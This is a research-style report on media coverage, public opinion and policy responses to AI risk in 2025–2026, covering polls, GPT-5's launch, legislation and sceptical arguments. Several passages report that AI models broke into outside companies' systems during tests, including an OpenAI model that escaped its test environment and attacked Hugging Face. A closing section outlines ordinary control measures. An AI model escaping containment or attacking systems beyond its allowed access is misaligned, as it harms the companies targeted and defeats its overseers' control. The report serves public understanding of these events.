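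Other events besides ChatGPT's launch contributed to this coverage. An analysis of American media reported by The Decoder found that coverage of chatbots in those months peaked on 7 and 8 February 2023, around the time Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Ryazanov and colleagues found that quotations and references to leaders made up a larger share of the coverage after ChatGPT's launch, which would fit a period when executives and campaigners were competing for attention.

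Pew's measure of concern rose sharply only once, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, at about the same time as coverage surged. The headline experiments described earlier show that reading about AI's dangers can change people's views of it a little, so the news may have contributed. But millions of people were also trying ChatGPT, and none of these studies can separate the two influences.

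*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, a 2025 study, examined 22,230 articles that ten technology sites published between 2006 and July 2024. It found that both positive and negative language increased after 2022, while the overall tone stayed positive. An earlier review of 30 studies had similarly found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

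Newspapers may also have encouraged readers to feel powerless. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that journalists often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. If lack of control is a major source of worry, as the psychometric research suggests, such coverage could unsettle readers regardless of how fast AI is improving.

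### Which risks the news covers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared news coverage in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories.

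| Country | Economic, social or environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination or toxic content | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

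These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they cover only free English-language news sites. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls.

American left-wing and right-wing outlets also described different dangers when they covered AI bias and safety. On bias, right-wing outlets wrote about AI that favours the left, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI that spreads far-right content or discriminates against people of colour. On safety, right-wing outlets tended to discuss catastrophe, and left-wing outlets weak safeguards. Readers on both sides could come to worry about AI but have very different ideas of how capable it is.

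*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers the same period in 27 countries. Of 16,312 articles that described harm from AI, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses or political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks or threats to people's rights. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. These made up about 3% of all the AI articles the team collected. GPT-4o was considerably less accurate at sorting harms in this study, so these shares are rough.

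This ranking resembles public opinion, since YouGov's respondents were also less worried about extinction than about fake videos or propaganda. News coverage may shape people's worries, or journalists may be responding to them. Environmental harm appeared in just 1.9% of the articles, although data centers had become a common complaint in American polls by 2026. The study ended in October 2024, so it would have missed any later change in coverage.

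### Does attention fade by itself?

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of measles coverage in Bangladesh, summarises its five stages:

1. A problem exists, but the public pays little attention to it.
2. People discover it with alarm.
3. They realise how much it would cost to solve.
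4. Their interest gradually declines.
5. Another issue takes its place, and attention stays low.

The problem may be as bad in the last stage of the cycle as in the second. *Risk Communication in Asian Countries* (2020) notes, however, that organisations set up while attention was high tend to remain after it falls.

Downs's account predicts that alarm about AI would surge after ChatGPT and then decline for a long time, even if the danger remained. The earlier falls in coverage give it only limited support. Journalists lost interest after 1987 because AI had disappointed people, not because anyone had worked out the cost of making it safe. The fall after 2019 may fit better, since the COVID-19 pandemic dominated the news in 2020, but Vicsek and colleagues did not test this explanation. Coverage then rose to a much higher level than before. Vicsek and colleagues warn against models with a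 single peak because enthusiasm for a technology can rise and fall several times.

AI also seems unlikely to follow the cycle. According to the Australian website ARRC (2022), Downs thought it applied to problems that don't directly affect most people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and aren't very exciting. AI companies are powerful, but most American adults have now used AI, and new models and incidents keep giving journalists something dramatic to report.

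Attention to particular risks may fade even if attention to AI does not. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of AI incidents into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of the reports, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went.

### Who makes a risk look larger or smaller?

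Roger Kasperson and colleagues gave a different account in 1988, which they called the social amplification of risk. An accident or warning signals a danger. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass the signal on and may strengthen or weaken it by what they select and how they explain it. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lawsuits, new laws and distrust of similar technologies. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, caused no immediate deaths but greatly increased opposition to nuclear power in the United States.

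If this account is right, AI coverage should depend on who is speaking as well as on how much harm has occurred. The study by Vicsek and colleagues gives some support for this. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. However, journalists may look for independent critics because a product has gone wrong, so the choice of sources may not have caused the difference in tone.

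If this account is right, some serious dangers will also receive little attention. For instance, most participants in Engagious's small focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, so even a striking event may not reach the public.

The theory is hard to disprove in the case of AI. To say that journalists have exaggerated a risk, we need to know how large it is, and nobody knows that for loss of control over AI. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can correctly use the theory to say that newspapers played the danger down before 2023, and a sceptic can just as correctly use it to say that they have exaggerated the danger since.

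### Do politicians follow the public, or the reverse?

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI and 74 that focused on it. Three researchers recorded who had written each piece and whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk. Despite the study's title, this method can't show whether newspapers set the agenda on AI.

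Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, people from companies wrote 15 and politicians wrote 14. Short-term risks were the emphasis of 31 pieces and long-term risks of 11. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Most of the politicians' pieces did not focus on risk. The number of pieces rose considerably from January 2023, mainly because of those about short-term risks.

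Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, are leading the Swedish debate, but their evidence shows only that academics wrote more opinion pieces. Politicians can also influence debate through speeches, interviews and laws, and newspaper editors may prefer experts on a technical subject. To find out who leads, researchers would need to measure the attention of the public, journalists and politicians separately and check whose changes first.

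In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) measured attention to AI in the United States, but only from 2017 to 2019. He counted 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*. He estimated how much one group's attention changed in weeks when another group's was one standard deviation (a measure of its normal variation) higher than usual.

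| Group with unusually high attention | Group that might respond | Change in attention | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Congress | +22.4% | Yes |
| *The New York Times* | Congress | +13.1% | Yes |
| Congress | *The New York Times* | +8.5% | Yes |
| Congress | Public | +2.4% | Yes |
| Public | *The New York Times* | +0.9% | No |
| *The New York Times* | Public | −0.1% | No |

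Because both groups in each pair might have been reacting to the same event, Schiff also tested whether each group's attention in the previous two weeks helped predict the others'. Again, Congress seemed to follow the public, not the reverse.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. It appeared for tweets about AI in general and about its economic promise, but not clearly for those about ethics. Schiff's results therefore give little reason to think public *worry* moved Congress in those years. People who tweeted with #AI before ChatGPT were far from typical, and tweeting takes a politician almost no effort. The relationship could be quite different now that most voters are familiar with AI.

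### Claims of a slowdown in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often journalists claimed in 2025 or 2026 that AI progress was slowing. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyses 20,581 headlines about AI, but the latest are from July 2025, the month before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

The nearest figures come from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Gizmodo reported that 27% of its top posts about AI were negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. GPT-5 came out in the third quarter, so it can't explain the first increase. A negative post might complain about a financial bubble, job losses or unreliable products without claiming that progress had stalled.

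Researchers could apply Fast and Horvitz's method to articles from August 2025 onwards to see whether journalists wrote less about AI's dangers when they thought the technology was stalling. The method would suit this question because it records complaints about slow progress separately from fear of losing control.

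## How policymakers responded to a perceived slowdown in 2025 and to incidents in 2026

In August 2025, many people in Washington decided that AI progress was slowing, but there is little sign that this changed policy. A year later, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and within weeks members of Congress were demanding hearings and drafting bills. No major federal law on AI safety had passed by the November 2026 midterms, although large majorities of Americans supported safety rules.

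### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

People expected a leap from GPT-5 partly because of its name. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch, quotes Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI. He said each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but that GPT-5 had not. OpenAI had aimed for a cheap model that many people could use.

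GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3 on several coding benchmarks. It did much worse than Grok 4, a competitor, on a set of puzzles that people find easy. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the field had reached "a point of diminishing returns".

The launch also went badly. GPT-5 was several models with a "router" that was supposed to pick one for each question. At first the router did not work properly, so many people were judging GPT-5 by its faster, weaker version. Users also ran into tight limits and disliked the new personality. According to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", and OpenAI brought back an older model.

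Tests at the time gave no sign of a slowdown. GPT-5 set a record on METR's time-horizon measure, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend". The following week, an OpenAI system scored high enough for a gold medal in an international programming contest for school students. The same week, METR reported that even when agents' code worked, it was often unusable without changes. This was a reason to doubt the agents' usefulness, but it didn't show that they had stopped improving.

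Frequent releases also made steady progress look slow. If a measure of ability doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizons had been doing, a company that releases a model every two years improves by a factor of about 11 each time (2^(24/7)), while one that releases a model every four months improves by a factor of about 1.5 (2^(4/7)). Both are progressing equally fast, but the first company's launches look more impressive. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from o3 but an enormous one from the original GPT-4.

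### What David Sacks concluded

The weekend after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post, in which he argued against one particular prediction. In that prediction, the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a "godlike superintelligence". Sacks thought the evidence pointed the other way:

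- The leading models had similar benchmark scores.
- Companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off.
- Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.
- Openly available models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- AI still could not set its own objectives, and people had to prompt it and check its work, so he considered predictions of mass job losses overhyped.

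He liked this situation because competition between five large American companies would speed up innovation and stop any one company, or a company allied with the state, from controlling AI.

Sacks praised "strong improvement" in the models and warned that the situation could change. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-runs Marginal Revolution, agreed with him and was "quite pleased" with GPT-5. Neither man made the mistake of thinking that AI had stalled.

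Sacks pointed to similar scores among competitors in August 2025, but we would expect those scores at that stage whether or not a rapid take-off was coming. People who predict one generally expect it to begin once AI can do most AI research, and nobody thought AI could do that yet. Close competition also doesn't make each company's models safe. In 2026, models from several competing companies broke into outside systems.

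Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, questioned Sacks's claim about jobs. He cited a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that layoffs rose 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". This evidence is also weak, because "technological updates" can cover much more than AI, and a company may prefer to blame technology for cuts it would have made anyway.

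Transformer's main reply was that officials like Sacks might now have "a false sense of security". In 2023, Altman had told Congress that releasing AI gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt. Transformer agreed but said that GPT-5 might have undone much of this work, because policymakers would hear that a slowdown was inevitable and see less need to prepare.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the episode with January 2025, when excitement over the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 model led many people to overestimate China's progress. In *GPT-5*, published under the name thezvi, he argued that the same kinds of error were now leading people to underestimate OpenAI's progress. He quoted Dave Kasten, an AI policy specialist, who said that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

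Mowshowitz feared that this impression could lead to bad decisions, but he did not blame it for the government's existing policies and saw GPT-5 as only "the latest talking point". The administration had already made an AI deal with the United Arab Emirates, and Sacks had long talked about the AI race in terms of market share.

### Whether the launch changed policy

Before the launch, some members of Congress were taking AGI seriously while others were trying to prevent states from regulating AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June 2025 at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill requiring AGI to obey the law and reflect human values. Republican Dusty Johnson said that anyone who didn't feel urgency was "not paying attention". That same month, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate removed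 from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Later in July, President Trump called for federal rules that would override those of the states.

California's SB 53 is the best test of whether the launch led lawmakers to drop or weaken safety bills in the following months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, less than eight weeks after the launch. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, had urged Newsom to oppose it. OpenAI had reportedly suggested that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice. That argument was about overlapping rules and didn't depend on how fast AI was progressing.

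On the same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI for federal evaluation before releasing it. Hawley had also opened an investigation of Meta in the week after the launch, because an internal document had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Concern about such conversations had little to do with whether GPT-5 was much better than o3.

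Opponents of state regulation also continued their efforts. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, and on 11 December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the launch affected any of these decisions, it was most likely the order, since Sacks worked on the policy and had just declared the doomers wrong. But the administration had wanted to override state rules before GPT-5 was released, so it probably would have issued a similar order anyway.

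The launch seems to have given opponents of regulation a new argument without visibly affecting what governments did. Some effects would be almost impossible to find, because a committee doesn't announce hearings it decides not to hold, and a legislator who lost interest in AGI that August had no reason to say so.

Public support for caution was also high after the launch. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. In a Future of Life Institute poll published in October, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Neither result has a matching figure from before the launch, so support could have fallen slightly after it.

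### Mythos and the incidents of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected customers because the model was so good at hacking. A House subcommittee met on 16 April to discuss AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, records that many members were openly anxious about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

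Other members worried about fake pornography, the use of AI in war, or AI's demand for energy, and one asked how to attract AI companies to congressional districts. Congress was paying attention to AI by then, but its members did not agree on what the problem was.

From July, OpenAI, Anthropic and later other developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In the OpenAI case, a model that was supposed to have no internet access escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to the Speaker to demand immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They noted that Anthropic had taken months to detect its own incidents and warned that worse could follow. They also wrote about job losses, an issue unrelated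 to the incidents.

In September, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and called the company's conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and House Democrats were planning a special committee on AI that could compel testimony. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, although Cruz had been trying to exempt AI companies from rules a year earlier.

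The White House had described a voluntary security framework to some technology companies in August but hadn't published the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for them, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

The European Union relied on an existing law, the AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. The companies may have a defence, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption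 covers these tests.

### Were the incidents a focusing event?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident, such as an oil spill or a plane crash, that moves an issue up the policy agenda, the list of subjects officials are seriously considering. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in the 1990s. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, the harm must be concentrated in some place or group, and officials and the public must learn about it at about the same time.

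The 2026 incidents meet most of these conditions. They surprised people outside the companies, they affected identifiable victims, and Casar and colleagues treated them mainly as warnings of greater harm. They don't fit the last condition well, because the companies knew about them before anyone else and chose when to announce them. In August, members of Congress were writing letters about the attack on Hugging Face, while most participants in Engagious's focus groups had still not heard of it. Officials seem to have noticed the incidents well before the general public did.

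A second test is whether officials acted *because of* the incidents. The reasons that they or reporters gave vary a good deal:

| Official action in 2026 | Main reason given |
| --- | --- |
| House roundtable, April | A general discussion of AI, in which many members raised Mythos |
| Letter from House Democrats, August | The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and job losses |
| Hawley's letter to OpenAI, September | The attack on Hugging Face |
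| Talks on a Senate safety bill, September | Largely the resignation of an Anthropic researcher |
| European Commission's questions, by October | The incidents |

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the Senate talks said his resignation was the main reason for the bill. Senators might have ignored him if AI models had not just broken into several companies, but we can't tell from the public record.

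In California, Newsom also signed two bills that month. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. These laws are poor evidence that the incidents affected policy, because legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the incidents. The incidents may still have made the bills easier to sign.

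John Kingdon, the political scientist who popularised the idea of a focusing event, argued that an event leads to new policy only when someone already has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. There were plenty of proposals in 2026. Around June, for example, the AI developer Anthropic suggested that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. The politics were less favourable in Washington, where the president opposed slowing AI down.

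California passed SB 53 in 2025 despite a widespread belief that AI progress was slowing, so such a belief does not always prevent regulation. The alarming incidents of 2026 did not quickly lead to federal law. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in late October, Representative Greg Casar was still promising to bring AI executives before Congress if his party won the House.

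But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between the two years came from the incidents. By the summer of 2026, AI was also much more capable, an election was approaching, and many voters blamed data centers for their electricity bills. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, which removed one obstacle to passing them. Any of these could have increased official attention even without the incidents.

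The United States and the European Union were responding to the same incidents, but the European Commission could demand answers using enforcement powers that had just taken effect, while American legislators first had to negotiate a law. This suggests that what an incident leads to depends a lot on which powers officials already have.

### How strongly the public supports regulation

Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 30% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed such standards.

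The 86% result on standards is more informative than the 91% result on guardrails, because few people would call guardrails unimportant, and the question about standards mentioned a drawback. It left out others, such as higher prices or a possible Chinese lead. In Balara's Fox News poll, respondents chose caution over competition with other countries by four to one, though the word "careful" may have made that option hard to reject.

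Other pollsters have found similar majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they saw. The institute campaigns on this subject, so it may have chosen weak alternatives. But Gallup also found majorities for government regulation and independent testing.

People agree much less about who should regulate AI, and Balara found no consensus. In late September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

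*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from the same week, gave the Democrats a lead of 42% to 29% on AI, which seems to conflict with AP-NORC's result. But Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC offered "neither" as an option, and many more people chose it. Quinnipiac also polled registered voters rather than all adults. The most likely explanation is that many voters leaned towards the Democrats on AI without having much confidence in them.

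### AI and the midterm elections

Very few voters said AI decided their vote in November. Hashim and colleagues cite an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

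These figures could understate AI's influence. A voter angry that a data center has raised her electricity bill might well tell a pollster that her main issue was the cost of living. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably affected issues that did decide votes, including the economy and corruption. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victory to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

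Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. This shows that strategists believed such advertisements would work, but the president was also unpopular, and Democrats might have won most of those races without mentioning AI.

The results of the AI industry's campaign spending are hard to interpret for the same reason. Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that the candidate it spent the most on in the general election lost,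 as did most Republicans supported by AI super PACs. Republicans lost in many places that November, regardless of who funded their advertisements.

Local votes on data centers gave a much clearer result, with opponents of development winning 40 of 41 contests, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. An issue usually reaches the ballot only where people are already arguing about it, so these places were not typical. Opposing a nearby data center is also different from supporting rules on AI models, though Persily thought wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw the data centers.

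### Why popular rules can fail to become law

A politician can safely ignore what most voters want on an issue if very few of them base their vote on it. Suppose a district has 200,000 voters and 1% of them, or 2,000, choose a candidate because of AI. If 90% of those 2,000 want stricter rules, a representative who blocks a popular AI bill loses at most 1,800 votes and gains up to 200. Now suppose a wealthy group will spend money against her if she supports the bill. Its advertisements can attack her over something other than AI, such as inflation. If they change one vote in 100, she loses 2,000 votes, so blocking the bill is slightly safer. The bill's many other supporters don't affect this calculation because they will vote the same way whatever she does.

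The data center measures avoided this problem because they covered only one subject. A voter who cared only a little about data centers could oppose them without giving up her preferred candidate on the economy, whereas in a congressional election she has to choose a whole set of policies at once.

Low salience doesn't always prevent action. When few voters will punish a legislator for either ignoring AI or regulating it, she has more freedom to follow her own judgement, her party's leaders or a persuasive expert. Some legislators may also think AI is more salient than it is. Representative Bill Foster, who supports a special committee on AI, told Politico that it is consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, when he talks to voters at home. But people who speak to their representative may care about AI much more than the average voter does.

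Even if a majority in Congress is determined to act, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. The election was mostly about subjects other than AI. The day after it, the Democrats seemed likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, still expected Congress to pass strict safety standards and mandatory testing in the first few months of 2027. He thought that Republicans would now be more willing to defy Trump, and that legislators would be less afraid of the industry's super PACs.

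Hashim said this outcome was not guaranteed. Two days later, he and his colleagues warned that the Democrats had won with many kinds of candidate, who agreed on little about AI. Politicians can easily agree to promise AI regulation, but a bill has to specify which models the government will test, who will test them and whether states can add their own rules.

### The industry's case against regulation

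Sacks has argued that much of the public's worry is artificial. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of campaign groups with $1 billion in funding. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks also noted that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States.

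The funding probably helps campaigners reach officials. Sanders, for example, invited a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute to brief members of Congress in September 2026. But the funding explains public opinion much less convincingly. The $1 billion covers efforts to study existential risk as well as reduce it, so much of it did not pay for persuasion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what these donors talk about. His claim fits the polls, in which extinction ranks low among Americans' worries about AI. The gap between China and the United States has many possible causes besides American campaign groups, including differences in government, news media and experience of economic growth.

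Opponents of regulation have also spent heavily. In June 2025, a group with funding from Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign supporting the moratorium on state AI rules. If spending can make people worry about AI, it should also be able to reassure them, but industry groups haven't managed to do that.

Competition with China is a more serious argument against regulating AI. In the summer of 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of web design code, at a lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Sacks criticised bans on data centers and proposals for the government to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Trump has given the same reason for refusing to slow AI down, according to the Associated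 Press.

Sacks is right that American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that anyone can download. If safety tests delay American companies by a year but don't delay Chinese ones, the most capable systems may be ones no American regulator has tested. How much this matters depends on how long the tests take and how large the American lead is, and one good result in web design is little evidence of either. Rules could also help the United States compete if they made AI companies harder to hack, because a stolen American model would be very valuable to a competitor.

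The public seems less concerned about the AI race with China than the White House is. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Sacks's position also changed less than his reasons for it. In August 2025, he opposed alarm about AI because no model was pulling far ahead of the others. In 2026, he opposed strict rules because a Chinese model was catching up. Both arguments may be sincere, but he would probably have wanted light regulation however the technology had developed.

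## Does slower progress justify less worry? The arguments and replies

People who think AI progress is slow often conclude that the public worries too much. This follows for some dangers but not others, and it depends partly on how long it takes to prepare. The argument usually goes like this:

1. AI could do serious harm only if it were far more capable than it is today.
2. Progress towards such AI is slow or has stalled.
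3. A danger that is far away, or may never come, deserves little attention now.
4. So people worry too much about AI.

People often leave out the third step, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it. David Sacks made a narrow version of the argument in a post after GPT-5 launched.

### El Louadi's case and the events of 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case. In response to the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, El Louadi argues that both depend on an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people far behind. The pessimists add that such a machine would probably have goals fatal to us.

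El Louadi is not relaxed about AI in general. He wants governments to concentrate on harms he considers observable, such as job losses, bias and the control of computing power by a few companies. His claim is that nobody had observed any step towards the catastrophe. Here is how his main factual premises have fared:

| Premise in November 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No AI had kept improving itself without people | Still true in this strict form, but METR thought AI had probably caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration |
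| Progress showed no sign of speeding up | METR's time horizons were doubling almost twice as fast as their earlier average |
| Nobody had observed serious misalignment (AI acting against its makers' intentions) | Models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests |
| Revenue lagged far behind investment | OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July |

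Some of his evidence was already weak when he published it. He calculated the line in his graph showing no sudden acceleration from the growth in computing power, rather than plotting test results. His formula assumes that a model's error falls smoothly as computing power rises, so the line would have looked smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself.

He also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose one model raises the best score from 50% to 66.1%, and years later another raises it from 88% to 91.6%. The first model removes 32% of the remaining errors and the second removes 30%, so progress by that measure has hardly slowed.

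El Louadi treats sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against one. But for nearly all of that time, computers could do almost no AI research, so people who expect an explosion and people who don't would both have predicted none in those years. Its absence so far therefore doesn't favor either view.

He could fairly reply that he asked for a case of *lethal* misalignment, and nobody has observed one. That is only slightly reassuring, since humanity might not survive the first case. He also acknowledged that his data did not rule out a later acceleration.

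His claim of a financial bubble has some support. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reported on 13 November that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29% in six months and those in the data center company CoreWeave 54%. He thought the bubble was bursting, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. A crash would be evidence that investors had paid too much, which can happen with a technology that works. The internet kept spreading after internet shares collapsed in 2000. But a crash could cut off money for data centers, which would be a better reason to expect slower progress than either of El Louadi's graphs.

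### Accepting progress and relying on ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on slow progress. They accept in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published a month after GPT-5 came out, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because the model disappointed them might not have understood that view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected slow human and organisational change to hold back AI's effects.

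Their confidence about safety comes from a distinction between capability and power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Many safety researchers want to make sure that a very powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from getting that much power, using methods that engineers already know:

- giving each system only the access it needs for its task
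- monitoring it while it works
- installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit
- making its actions reversible where possible

They expect businesses to want these controls anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

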